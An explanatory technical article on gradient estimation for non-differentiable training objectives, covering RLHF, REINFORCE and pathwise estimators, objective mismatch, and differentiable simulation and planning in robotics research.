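# Training language models on evaluation metrics that cannot be differentiated

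## Why an evaluation score gives no direct gradient

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To write an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Developers train the network by gradient descent. They choose a number that measures how badly the network did, compute its derivative with respect to each weight, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the number. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the number to the weights, one operation at a time, so it cannot continue past an operation that has no usable derivative.

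In pretraining, a network learns to predict existing text, and backpropagation can compute the gradient of its loss directly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, and it varies smoothly with the weights. But people rarely judge a finished model by this loss. They ask whether it solved the arithmetic problem, whether its code runs, or whether readers prefer its answers to a rival's. Such a measure is the model's *final evaluation*, and for language models it is usually a *non-differentiable metric*, meaning a score whose derivative with respect to the output is zero, undefined or unavailable. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that backpropagation alone suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. A typical language-model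 evaluation meets neither condition, because the model samples its text at random and the score changes in jumps.

### The three parts of RLHF

The problem often arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the technique into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a *reward model* to these choices. The reward model is a second network, usually a language model with a small added layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the third step, the language model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm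 adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

Backpropagation handles the second step without trouble. If a person preferred answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ on prompt $x$, the loss for that comparison is

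$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the person picks $y_c$. The two texts stay fixed and only the reward model's weights move, so every operation is smooth. In the third step the texts themselves come out of the network in training. That network is the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a probability distribution over actions; here an action is the choice of the next token. The reward model returns one number for the whole answer and none for the tokens inside it.

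*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists MMLU (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), and the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval among the usual final evaluations. It describes the reward model, policy and evaluation as numerically decoupled, meaning that each has its own objective and no derivative passes from the evaluation back to either network. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This can bring the training score much closer to the evaluation score, but the program's score has no derivative either.

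### What common metrics return

*Exact match* extracts a string from the model's answer, compares it with a reference and returns 1 or 0. Some benchmarks look for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is:", while others search the whole text for a pattern. If the extraction misses a correct answer, the score is 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Lambert warns that scores can plummet when a model writes in a format that the benchmark was not designed to handle.

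A benchmark can score multiple-choice questions without generating any text, by reading the probability that the network assigns to each option. Those probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, but the benchmark then picks the most probable option and marks it right or wrong, so the score still changes in jumps.

*Unit tests* run a generated program on prepared inputs and report whether it passes, or what share of the tests it passes. One missing bracket can drop the score from full marks to zero. *BLEU*, an older metric for machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with a reference translation. It combines the proportions for the four sequence lengths in a geometric mean and penalizes output that is too short. BLEU changes in finer steps than exact match, but it still depends on whole-number counts, so it does not change smoothly. *Win rate*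 is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a comparison model. If the judge is a person, there is no formula to differentiate. If the judge is another language model, its verdict is usually a discrete choice, and the developer often has no access to its weights.

### Two places where backpropagation stops

The first break is in the sampling. For each next token the network computes a raw score, the *logit* $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

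$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Every step so far is smooth, but then the program draws a token. It can do this by laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picking a random point $u$ on the line, and taking the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose three tokens A, B and C each have a third of the line, and a small change in the weights lengthens A's stretch from 0.333 to 0.334. If $u$ is 0.2, the program draws A both before and after the change. If $u$ is 0.6, it draws B both times. For nearly every value of $u$ the token stays the same, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero. For the few values near a boundary, the token jumps to another one, and the derivative does not exist at the jump. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) sets the gradient of any sampling operation to 0 by convention. Taking the most probable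 token instead of a random one does not help, because that token also stays the same until it suddenly changes.

The second break is the metric itself, which may be a step function (exact match), a program (unit tests) or a person (win rate).

Discrete sampling and a non-differentiable metric each block the gradient, and either can occur without the other. A robot arm that must put a peg in a hole sends continuous voltages to its motors, so small changes in the policy make small changes in the action, but a success signal of 1 or 0 is not a differentiable metric. RLHF with a reward model mainly has the sampling problem. The reward model is a neural network that represents each token as a vector of real numbers, so one can compute how the score would change if the vector for "cat" moved slightly. But the policy can only choose among existing tokens, and none of them corresponds to that slightly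 moved vector. Replacing the human judge with a network therefore makes the metric differentiable but leaves the sampling discrete.

### The expected score is smooth

A single sampled answer gives backpropagation nothing to work with, but the average score over all the answers that the policy might give is another matter. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, this average is

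$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$ and $r(x,y)$ is its score. Wherever the score comes from, in this formula it is a fixed number attached to a fixed text. The weights enter only through the probabilities, and those are smooth. Schulman and colleagues' condition for differentiating such an average by way of the probabilities asks for continuity in the parameters and for none in the sampled variable. The line from 0 to 1 shows why averaging helps: when A's stretch grows by 0.001, almost no individual draw changes, but the share of draws that land on A grows by precisely 0.001, and the average score registers it.

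Take the smallest case that is still a choice among tokens. The answer is one token long, the vocabulary is A, B and C, all three logits are equal, and the metric gives A a score of 1 and the others 0. Each token has probability 1/3, so $J = p_A = 1/3$. The derivatives of the softmax are standard:

$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial z_A} = p_A(1-p_A) = \frac{2}{9}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_A}{\partial z_B} = -p_A\,p_B = -\frac{1}{9},$$

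with the same value, −1/9, for C. The gradient exists and points where one would want it to, towards a higher logit for A and lower logits for B and C. Adding the gradient to the logits once lifts the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.411. For any scores and any number of tokens the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(r_k - J),$$

so gradient ascent raises the logits of tokens that score above the policy's current average and lowers those of tokens that score below it.

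This was easy because there were only three answers to score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible answers of twenty tokens. Nobody can score them all, so the sum and its gradient must be estimated from samples, and this estimation is what makes training on a non-differentiable metric difficult.

The smoothness of $J$ also depends on random sampling. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the policy gives one fixed answer per prompt and $J$ becomes a step function of the weights, like the metric itself. A developer who trains at a temperature above zero and evaluates at zero is optimizing a smoothed version of the evaluation. Evaluators often used temperature zero for multiple-choice tests, but Lambert reports that they almost always use a temperature above zero for the reasoning models that have appeared since late 2024.

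### Two estimators

The *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE or the likelihood-ratio method, differentiates the probabilities and leaves the score alone. Its derivation needs one identity, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is the rule for the derivative of a logarithm turned round:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

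The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so we can approximate it by drawing $N$ answers, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that answer's log-probability and taking the mean. (The "score function" in the name is the statistical term for that gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and is unrelated to the evaluation score.) An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the same quantities as in pretraining, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient without passing through the sampling step or the metric.

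This estimator needs only the score's value on the sampled answers. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) counts it among the most general estimators for this reason, since it works with any function that can be run, including a black-box simulator. It does require that a small change in the policy's parameters not move the boundary between possible and impossible outcomes. The survey gives a counterexample in which a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$ and the score is the number itself. The true derivative of the average score is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. A softmax policy meets this requirement because it never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

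The *pathwise estimator*, or reparameterization, differentiates the score itself. It requires a way to write the sample as a differentiable function of the parameters and of some noise whose distribution does not depend on them, $y = g(\varepsilon, \theta)$. A draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, for instance, is $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. With the noise held fixed, the chain rule runs from the score through the sample to the parameters:

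$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big(\nabla_\theta\, r(x, g(\varepsilon,\theta))\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

Backpropagation, averaged over the sampling noise, requires the derivative of the score with respect to the output and the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. The first is unavailable because the metric is not differentiable, and the second is unavailable because sampling produces discrete tokens.

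### Bias and variance

An estimator $\hat g$ of the gradient is random because it depends on which samples are drawn. Its *bias* is its average value minus the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}(\hat g) - \nabla_\theta J$. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average. Averaging the estimates from $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because they allow proofs that training converges, and low variance because it allows larger, and therefore fewer, steps.

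The pathwise and score-function estimators can both be unbiased yet differ in variance, as a continuous example shows. Let $x$ be normal with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation 1, and let the score be $x^2$. The expected score is $\mu^2 + 1$, so its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is 2. From a single sample, the pathwise estimate is $2x$ and the score-function estimate is $x^2(x-1)$. Both have mean 2, so both are unbiased, but the pathwise estimate has variance 4 and the score-function estimate has variance 30. The score-function estimator would need 7.5 times as many samples to be as accurate here. Other scores can reverse the order, and Mohamed and colleagues stress that no ranking of the estimators holds for every function.

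In the three-token example, backpropagating through the draw with the derivative of sampling taken as zero gives a gradient of 0 every time. This estimate has no variance, but it is wrong by 2/9 on A's logit. The score-function estimator is unbiased, but on average two draws in three land on B or C, score 0 and contribute an estimate of zero. Lambert names such sparse scores, mostly zeros and ones, as one reason the variance is high in practice. Developers reduce it by subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, from each score before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability.

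Pathwise estimators cannot, in general, give exact gradients for discrete choices. For common discrete variables, He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that no way of weighting the score's derivative at the sampled point gives an unbiased estimate for every differentiable score. For example, let $z$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let the score be $f(z) = 3z^2 - 2z^3$. The expected score is $p$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. But $f'(0) = f'(1) = 0$, so an estimator that uses only the derivatives at the two outcomes returns zero, whatever the weights. The gradient depends on the difference between the scores of the two options, which the derivative at either option may not reflect. Methods that backpropagate through token choices therefore accept some bias or use more information than the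 derivative.

### Objective mismatch

Bias and variance describe how well an estimator recovers the gradient of a given score. They don't measure whether that score is the right one to optimize, and a developer with an exact gradient may still be optimizing the wrong one. This problem came up in robotics and control before anyone applied its name to language models.

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent first learns a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. A planner then uses these predictions to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) observed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the two stages optimize different objectives. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed next states, while the planner maximizes the *return*, the sum of rewards over the task. They gave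 the name *objective mismatch* to the problem of optimizing one objective in the hope that another will improve with it.

The practice of fitting the dynamics first comes from system identification, a branch of control engineering. Engineers in that field collect data across the whole range of states before fitting a model, and a model that is accurate everywhere will work for any task. A reinforcement-learning agent is meant to work with little data, most of it collected near its own path towards the goal. Its model will inevitably be wrong somewhere, and the likelihood does not measure which errors matter to the task.

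Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward across 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole, in which a moving cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when tested on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole state space. They also followed cartpole models through training. For the models that output probabilities, reward peaked at a very different point in training from where prediction error on held-out data was lowest.

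"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes an attack on a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176. The attack changed only the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to lower the reward without hurting the likelihood. Because the cumulative reward has no usable derivative, the attack had to use CMA-ES, a search method that works from scores alone. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model can be accurate by the training measure and still control poorly, though the parameters were chosen adversarially and ordinary training might seldom reach them. The survey of 3,400 models is better evidence of how common the problem is, but it covers two simulated tasks and one planning method.

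Lambert and Calandra later applied the term "objective mismatch", from model-based reinforcement learning, to RLHF, where the reward model takes the place of the dynamics model and the final evaluation adds a third objective. In control, the most direct remedy is to train the dynamics model on the return itself, which requires differentiating through the planner or the simulated world.

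## The case for differentiating through a simulator or planner

Robotics researchers train many policies in a simulator, a program that computes the next state of a scene from its current state and the robot's action. The state $s_t$ lists positions and velocities, the action $a_t$ lists motor forces, and a transition function $f$ gives the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Most of $f$ is arithmetic on continuous quantities, so a programmer can write it to also return the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and action. Such a program is a *differentiable simulator*. Training in one avoids both of the breaks that stop backpropagation in a language model, because forces are continuous and the researcher can choose a smooth reward.

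### The backward pass through a rollout

A *rollout* is one simulated attempt at a task. The policy looks at $s_0$ and picks an action $a_0 = \pi_\theta(s_0)$, the simulator computes $s_1$, the policy picks $a_1$, and so on up to a last state $s_T$. Suppose that only this last state earns a reward, $R(s_T)$. The backward pass starts from $g_T = \partial R/\partial s_T$, the derivative of the reward with respect to the last state, and works back one step at a time:

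$$g_t = g_{t+1}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial s_t}\right).$$

A small change in $s_t$ affects $s_{t+1}$ through the physics (the first term) and also through the policy, which would have picked a slightly different action (the second term). At every step the policy's weights also influence the action directly. Adding up these influences gives the gradient for the weights:

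$$\nabla_\theta R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

If earlier states also earn rewards, each reward adds its derivative at the step where it occurs. If the policy is random, the program draws the noise beforehand and holds it fixed, as in any pathwise estimate. Researchers call the whole procedure *backpropagation through time* (BPTT).

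A point mass on a line is enough to show the numbers. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, used this system as the simplest of four test tasks. A force $a_t$ changes the velocity $v$, and the velocity changes the position $p$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,(a_t - 0.5\,v_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,v_{t+1}.$$

Suppose the mass starts at rest at 0, its target is at 1, and a force of 0.5 is applied twice. The score is $-(p_2 - 1)^2$, which depends only on the final position $p_2$. The forward pass gives velocities of 0.05 and 0.0975 and a final position of 0.01475. In the backward pass, the derivative of the score with respect to the final position is $2(1 - 0.01475) \approx 1.97$. One unit of the second force moves the final position by 0.01, so the score's derivative with respect to that force is about 0.020. The derivative for the first force is 0.038, nearly twice as large,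 because that force affects the mass's motion over two steps. Both derivatives come from a single attempt. A score-function estimator would use only the score, so it would need many attempts with randomly varied forces to estimate which force mattered more.

The difference grows with the number of actions, because the backward pass returns a separate derivative for every motor at every step, while the reward is a single number no matter how many motors the robot has.

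### Short windows closed by a learned value function

Real tasks are longer than two steps. In a rollout of a thousand steps, the backward pass multiplies a thousand factors together, and the product can explode or vanish. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, measured a gradient norm above a million on a simulated humanoid. Their algorithm, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), avoids the long product by cutting the rollout into windows of $h$ steps and maximizing, in each window,

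$$\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+h-1} \gamma^{\,t-t_0} R(s_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^{h}\, V(s_{t_0+h}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. $V$ is a *value function*, or critic, a second network that predicts the total discounted reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards. Because $V$ is a network, backpropagation can run from its prediction to the last state of the window, then through the simulator to the actions. An action that brings no reward within the window but leaves the robot well placed therefore still gets credit. After each policy update, the algorithm fits $V$ to the rewards from the latest rollouts. The next window begins where the last one ended, but gradients do not pass between windows. Xu and colleagues found that windows of 32 steps, with 64 parallel simulations, worked on all their tasks.

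They also had to make the physics smooth. When a foot touches the ground, the force on it switches on abruptly. Their simulator replaces this jump with a spring-like force that grows as the foot sinks slightly into the floor, and it treats joint limits the same way. They also wrote every reward as a differentiable function. So the problem was differentiable partly because the researchers made it so.

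Xu and colleagues compared SHAC with two established methods that treat the simulator as a black box. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used refinement of the score-function estimator that limits how far each update can move the policy. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns from stored past experience as well as new attempts. They ran all the methods on the same type of hardware, tuned each one's settings separately, and averaged the results over five runs.

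The hardest task was to make the lower half of a humanoid run by controlling 152 muscles. SHAC reached PPO's final reward in about 35 minutes and 1.7 million simulation steps. It was 17 times faster than PPO with 382 times fewer samples, and 30 times faster than SAC with 170 times fewer. After an hour and a half, it had found a policy with twice the reward of the best policy either rival found in more than ten hours of training. On a cart-and-pole task, the black-box methods were competitive in time, and PPO learned faster than SHAC early in training. A backward pass through the simulator took about twice as long as a forward pass, so using gradients saves time only if it greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

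The algorithm needed both the critic and the short window. Without the critic, it learned no reasonable policy on any of the four main tasks, because it ignored rewards beyond the window. Xu and colleagues varied the window from 4 to 128 steps on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and got the best rewards at 16 and 32. With plain BPTT and 128-step windows, the same robot learned to lean forward and stand still.

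### What later experiments found

*Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) reports an experiment that removed the second term in the backward recursion, the effect of a state on the policy's later choices, and kept the effect through the physics. A one-line change to the SHAC code stopped gradients from flowing back through the policy's observations. With all settings as in the original SHAC, performance stayed comparable over five seeds (repetitions with different random starting values). On those tasks, at least, the derivative through the physics seems to provide most of the useful signal.

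Deng (June 2026) compared backpropagation through the simulator with PPO, using the same networks, optimizer and input normalization for both, so the methods differed mainly in where the gradient came from. The tasks involved the point mass on a line, a point mass that must avoid two obstacles in a plane, a T-shaped block that must be pushed into a given pose, and a robot arm with seven joints. The last two columns of the table give the number of steps PPO took to reach a set return, divided by the number backpropagation took.

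| Task | Final return, PPO | Final return, backpropagation | Ratio of simulation steps | Ratio of gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | −7.14 ± 3.87 | −5.66 ± 1.28 | 1.80 | 6.72 |
| Point mass with obstacles | −64.89 ± 11.92 | −14.59 ± 3.36 | 1.37 | 9.2 |
| T-shaped block | −12.29 ± 12.13 | 0.29 ± 0.76 | 1.07 | 3.89 |
| Seven-joint arm | −0.09 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 4.34 | 15.93 |

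Backpropagation did better on every task, but it saved far fewer samples than on Xu and colleagues' task with 152 muscles. That fits the idea that the advantage grows with the number of actions, since these tasks have only one to seven actions. Deng also chose tasks with smooth rewards and deterministic physics, which favour the pathwise estimator.

The study's results are uncertain. It is a single-author preprint that leaves the code version and graphics card blank. It reports a success rate of 20 percent for the obstacle task in its main results and 100 percent in a later experiment on the same task. The step counts for that task measure how long it took to reach a return of −10, yet both methods ended below that return on average. On the arm task, the success rate was also 20 percent, even though the return was much higher than PPO's. The reward on that task is for being close to the target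 pose, while success requires the hand to be within 5 millimetres of it, and an accurate gradient of the reward did not correct this mismatch.

In Deng's tests of window length on the obstacle task, training with 10-step windows and a learned value function ended with no successes. Adding up the rewards observed in later windows instead gave a success rate of 90 percent. With 50-step windows, both versions reached 100 percent. Each setting was run only once, but the result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that very short windows make training rely too heavily on the value function.

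A policy can also fit its simulator too closely. In *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) trained Ant with SHAC and with PPO, then changed the stiffness and damping of its contact with the ground. SHAC had the higher peak reward, but its reward fell faster as conditions moved away from those in training. They suggest that exact gradients lead the policy into narrow optima, whereas the noise in PPO's estimates leads it to flatter ones. They modified SHAC to take its gradient at a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is especially high. This made the policy more robust but required two forward and backward passes per update instead of one. The changed conditions were also simulated, so the experiment only approximates a transfer to a real robot.

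### Making a logical specification differentiable

All of these studies started with a hand-written smooth reward, but many goals aren't smooth. The goal "never drop below this height, speed up, then stop" is either met or not, much as a program either passes its tests or fails them.

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) starts from goals of this kind. Linear temporal logic is a formal language that combines simple propositions about a state, such as "speed below 10 m/s", with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Standard software turns a formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a small number of internal states depending on which propositions currently hold. Some of these states are accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton keeps returning to an accepting state forever.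 An earlier construction gives a small reward only when the automaton visits an accepting state. With suitable discounting, the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula, so the objective is correct. But it has no useful derivative, because propositions flip between true and false and the automaton jumps between states.

Their solution is a *relaxation*, which replaces a discrete choice with a continuous mixture so that derivatives exist. Each proposition has the form $g(s) > 0$ for some smooth function $g$, and the relaxed version replaces its truth value with a probability:

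$$\Pr(g(s) > 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(s)}}.$$

For "speed below 10 m/s" one can take $g = 100 - v^2$. The proposition has probability 0.88 at 9.9 m/s, 0.5 at 10 m/s, and 0.12 at 10.1 m/s. The automaton now has a probability for each state instead of occupying a single one, and every step updates these probabilities by a matrix multiplication. The reward is proportional to the total probability on accepting states. Every operation is smooth, so a gradient can pass from the formula through the automaton and the physics to the policy.

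In a simple parking problem, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at a constant rate $a$, so it stops after $50/a$ metres. It must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres away, without touching the grass just beyond. It satisfies the formula exactly when $a$ is between 2.5 and 5 m/s². As a function of $a$, the satisfaction probability is therefore flat except for a sharp drop at each end of this range. The relaxed return follows the discrete return closely but slopes at the edges. Elsewhere its slope is slight, and a noisy estimate of it can easily have the wrong sign, so the pathwise estimator's lower variance is especially useful there.

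Bozkurt and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between the relaxed and the discrete return. Their proof assumes that in the worst case all propositions are misjudged at once, so the bound gets tighter as a formula gets more propositions. But a single misjudged proposition can be enough to move an automaton to the wrong state, so the bound may be too low for some formulas.

The experiments used a cart-pole and three simulated legged robots, with five seeds each. The legged robots had to keep the torso above a critical height, repeatedly return to a safer height, accelerate past a set speed and then stop. SHAC and a variant with adaptive windows trained on the relaxed objective by backpropagation, while PPO and SAC used it as a black-box score. Returns lie between 0 and 1 and approximate the probability of satisfying the formula.

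On the cart, the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition gives a reward. The two backpropagating methods passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, but every SAC run and one PPO run had learned nothing useful after 100 million. On the one-legged robot, the backpropagating methods again passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, whereas PPO needed the full 100 million to converge. On the two-legged robot, they passed 0.9, and PPO settled at a lower value. Across the tasks, the backpropagating methods achieved up to twice the return.

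Bozkurt and colleagues ran two control experiments, which showed that the gain came from the gradient through the relaxed objective rather than from smoother reward values. With the discrete reward, SHAC and its variant mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, and found no reasonable policy for the two-legged and four-legged robots. PPO and SAC did equally well with the discrete and the relaxed reward. When the researchers simplified the formulas, every method eventually passed 0.9, which suggests that the robots were not the obstacle. They add that the approach does not extend directly to problems with discrete states and actions.

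### Rewards with a non-differentiable part

Rewards in robotics are often smooth except for one term. In drone racing, a designer might reward the drone for approaching the next gate and add a fixed bonus for flying through it. The bonus is a constant that the program adds only when the drone passes the gate, so its derivative is zero and it contributes nothing to the gradient computed by backpropagation through time (BPTT). That gradient therefore optimizes the reward without the bonus, which a drone can satisfy by hovering beside the gate.

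Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABPT*, kept the simulator's gradient and added another that includes the bonus. They train a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and its training targets include every bonus that the drone collected. The policy then maximizes the average of two objectives:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k R(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^N Q(s_N,a_N)\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,Q(s_0,a_0).$$

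The term in large parentheses sends gradients through $N$ steps of simulated physics, much as in SHAC, and the last term sends them through the network alone. A network is smooth even where the reward it predicts jumps, so $Q$ can rise gradually as small changes in the action make a bonus more likely. Li and colleagues also start new rollouts from states the drone has visited before, so that training covers more situations.

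They tested the method on four quadrotor tasks and also flew it on real drones. Hovering and tracking a circle have fully differentiable rewards, while landing and racing through four gates each add a yes-or-no term. *VisFly-Lab* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up, compared the method with BPTT, SHAC and PPO on these tasks, using five seeds. The method reached the highest reward on all four. In racing, BPTT came last, SHAC did much worse than PPO, and the new method learned about as fast as PPO but ended with a higher reward. In landing, ignoring the yes-or-no term did BPTT little harm, because the smooth terms already rewarded slowing down and descending.

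Removing only the objective that passes through the simulated physics made landing much worse but, surprisingly, hardly changed racing. Where the yes-or-no bonus decided the outcome, nearly all the useful gradient came from the learned network rather than the simulator. The network is a *surrogate*, an objective used in place of the real one because it is easier to optimize, and the accuracy of its predictions limits how good the policy can be. A reward model plays a similar role in RLHF.

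Li and colleagues also tried the more obvious solution, replacing the gate bonus with a smooth function that rises steeply near the gate. One version passed about as many gates as their own method, but its results varied much more between runs. The smoothed reward supplied a gradient but no longer required passing the gate. A drone could keep collecting it by hovering nearby, and some policies did that instead of flying on. Bozkurt and colleagues' relaxation is less prone to this problem because it keeps the automaton, which distinguishes nearly meeting a condition from meeting it and moving on.

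### Training the world model on the return

All these methods require a hand-written simulator. An agent without one can learn a dynamics model from data and plan with it. Objective mismatch first appeared in this setting. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers that propose solutions.

The usual justification for training a model on prediction accuracy is a theorem that limits how wrong its estimate of a policy's return can be. If the policy acts as it did when the data were collected, the error is at most

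$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\varepsilon$ measures the average gap between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 1,400. No return in that setting can exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty until $\varepsilon$ is far smaller. There is another theoretical argument for training on predictions: for an agent that keeps track of all its uncertainty about the model, learning from one-step transitions is optimal. Wei and colleagues note that maintaining that uncertainty is generally intractable.

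They sort the solutions into four families. *Distribution correction* compensates for training on data from the wrong model or an outdated policy. *Control as inference* derives the objectives of the model and the policy from a single probabilistic inference problem. *Value equivalence*, the most common family, requires only that the model give the same value estimates as the real environment, even if it is wrong about everything else. *Differentiable planning* makes the planning computation differentiable, so that the model and the policy can be trained towards the same objective.

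Differentiable planning has a two-level structure. Write $\psi$ for the weights of the world model, $J_\psi(\theta)$ for the return of policy $\theta$ inside that model, and $J(\theta)$ for its return in the real environment. The problem is then

$$\max_\psi\; J\big(\theta^*(\psi)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\max_\theta\, J_\psi(\theta).$$

The inner level finds the best plan it can under the learned model. The outer level adjusts the model until the resulting plan works in the real environment, whether or not the model's predictions become more accurate. Improving $\psi$ by gradient ascent requires knowing how the planner's solution changes with the model, and three algorithms obtain this derivative in different ways.

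TreeQN, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds a small planner into the network. From the current state, a learned transition function predicts the result of each available action, then of each action that could follow, down to a fixed depth. The network then passes the estimated values back up this tree, taking a smoothed maximum over the actions at each branch. The planner expands every action instead of sampling one, so the whole computation is differentiable even though the actions are discrete. Training adjusts the transition function to improve the final value estimates. TreeQN beat a comparable learner without a tree on a box-pushing task and several Atari games. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so TreeQN suits problems with few actions.

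Optimal Model Design avoids differentiating the planner's steps altogether. It relies on the implicit function theorem, which applies whenever a solution satisfies an equation $F(\theta, \psi) = 0$. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\psi} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \psi}.$$

Suppose a planner's answer is the number $\theta$ for which $\theta + \theta^3 = \psi$. At $\psi = 2$ the answer is 1, and the implicit function theorem gives a derivative of $1/(1 + 3\theta^2) = 1/4$. Raising $\psi$ to 2.04 moves the answer to about 1.01, which matches this derivative. The derivative doesn't depend on how the planner found the solution or how many iterations it took.

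Nikishin and colleagues (2022) applied this theorem to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The learned model determines the solution of that equation, so the model's weights can be trained by differentiating through the solution. The method did better than maximum likelihood when the model was too small or had the wrong form to fit the environment, so that some errors were unavoidable and training determined which ones. According to Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, the method's derivation covers only policies computed by applying a softmax to the action values. They extend the approach to policy networks trained by policy gradients, using the condition that the gradient is zero once training has converged.

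The differentiable cross-entropy method modifies a popular planner, the cross-entropy method. The original draws many candidate action sequences from a normal distribution, scores them in the model, refits the distribution to the best few and repeats. Selecting the best few is a discrete choice, so no gradient passes through it. Amos and Yarats (2020) replaced this choice with soft weights between 0 and 1, so that a small change in a candidate's score makes a small change in its influence. The planned action then has a derivative with respect to the model's parameters. On simulated running and walking tasks, they used this derivative to fine-tune parts of the controller to increase the return it actually achieved.

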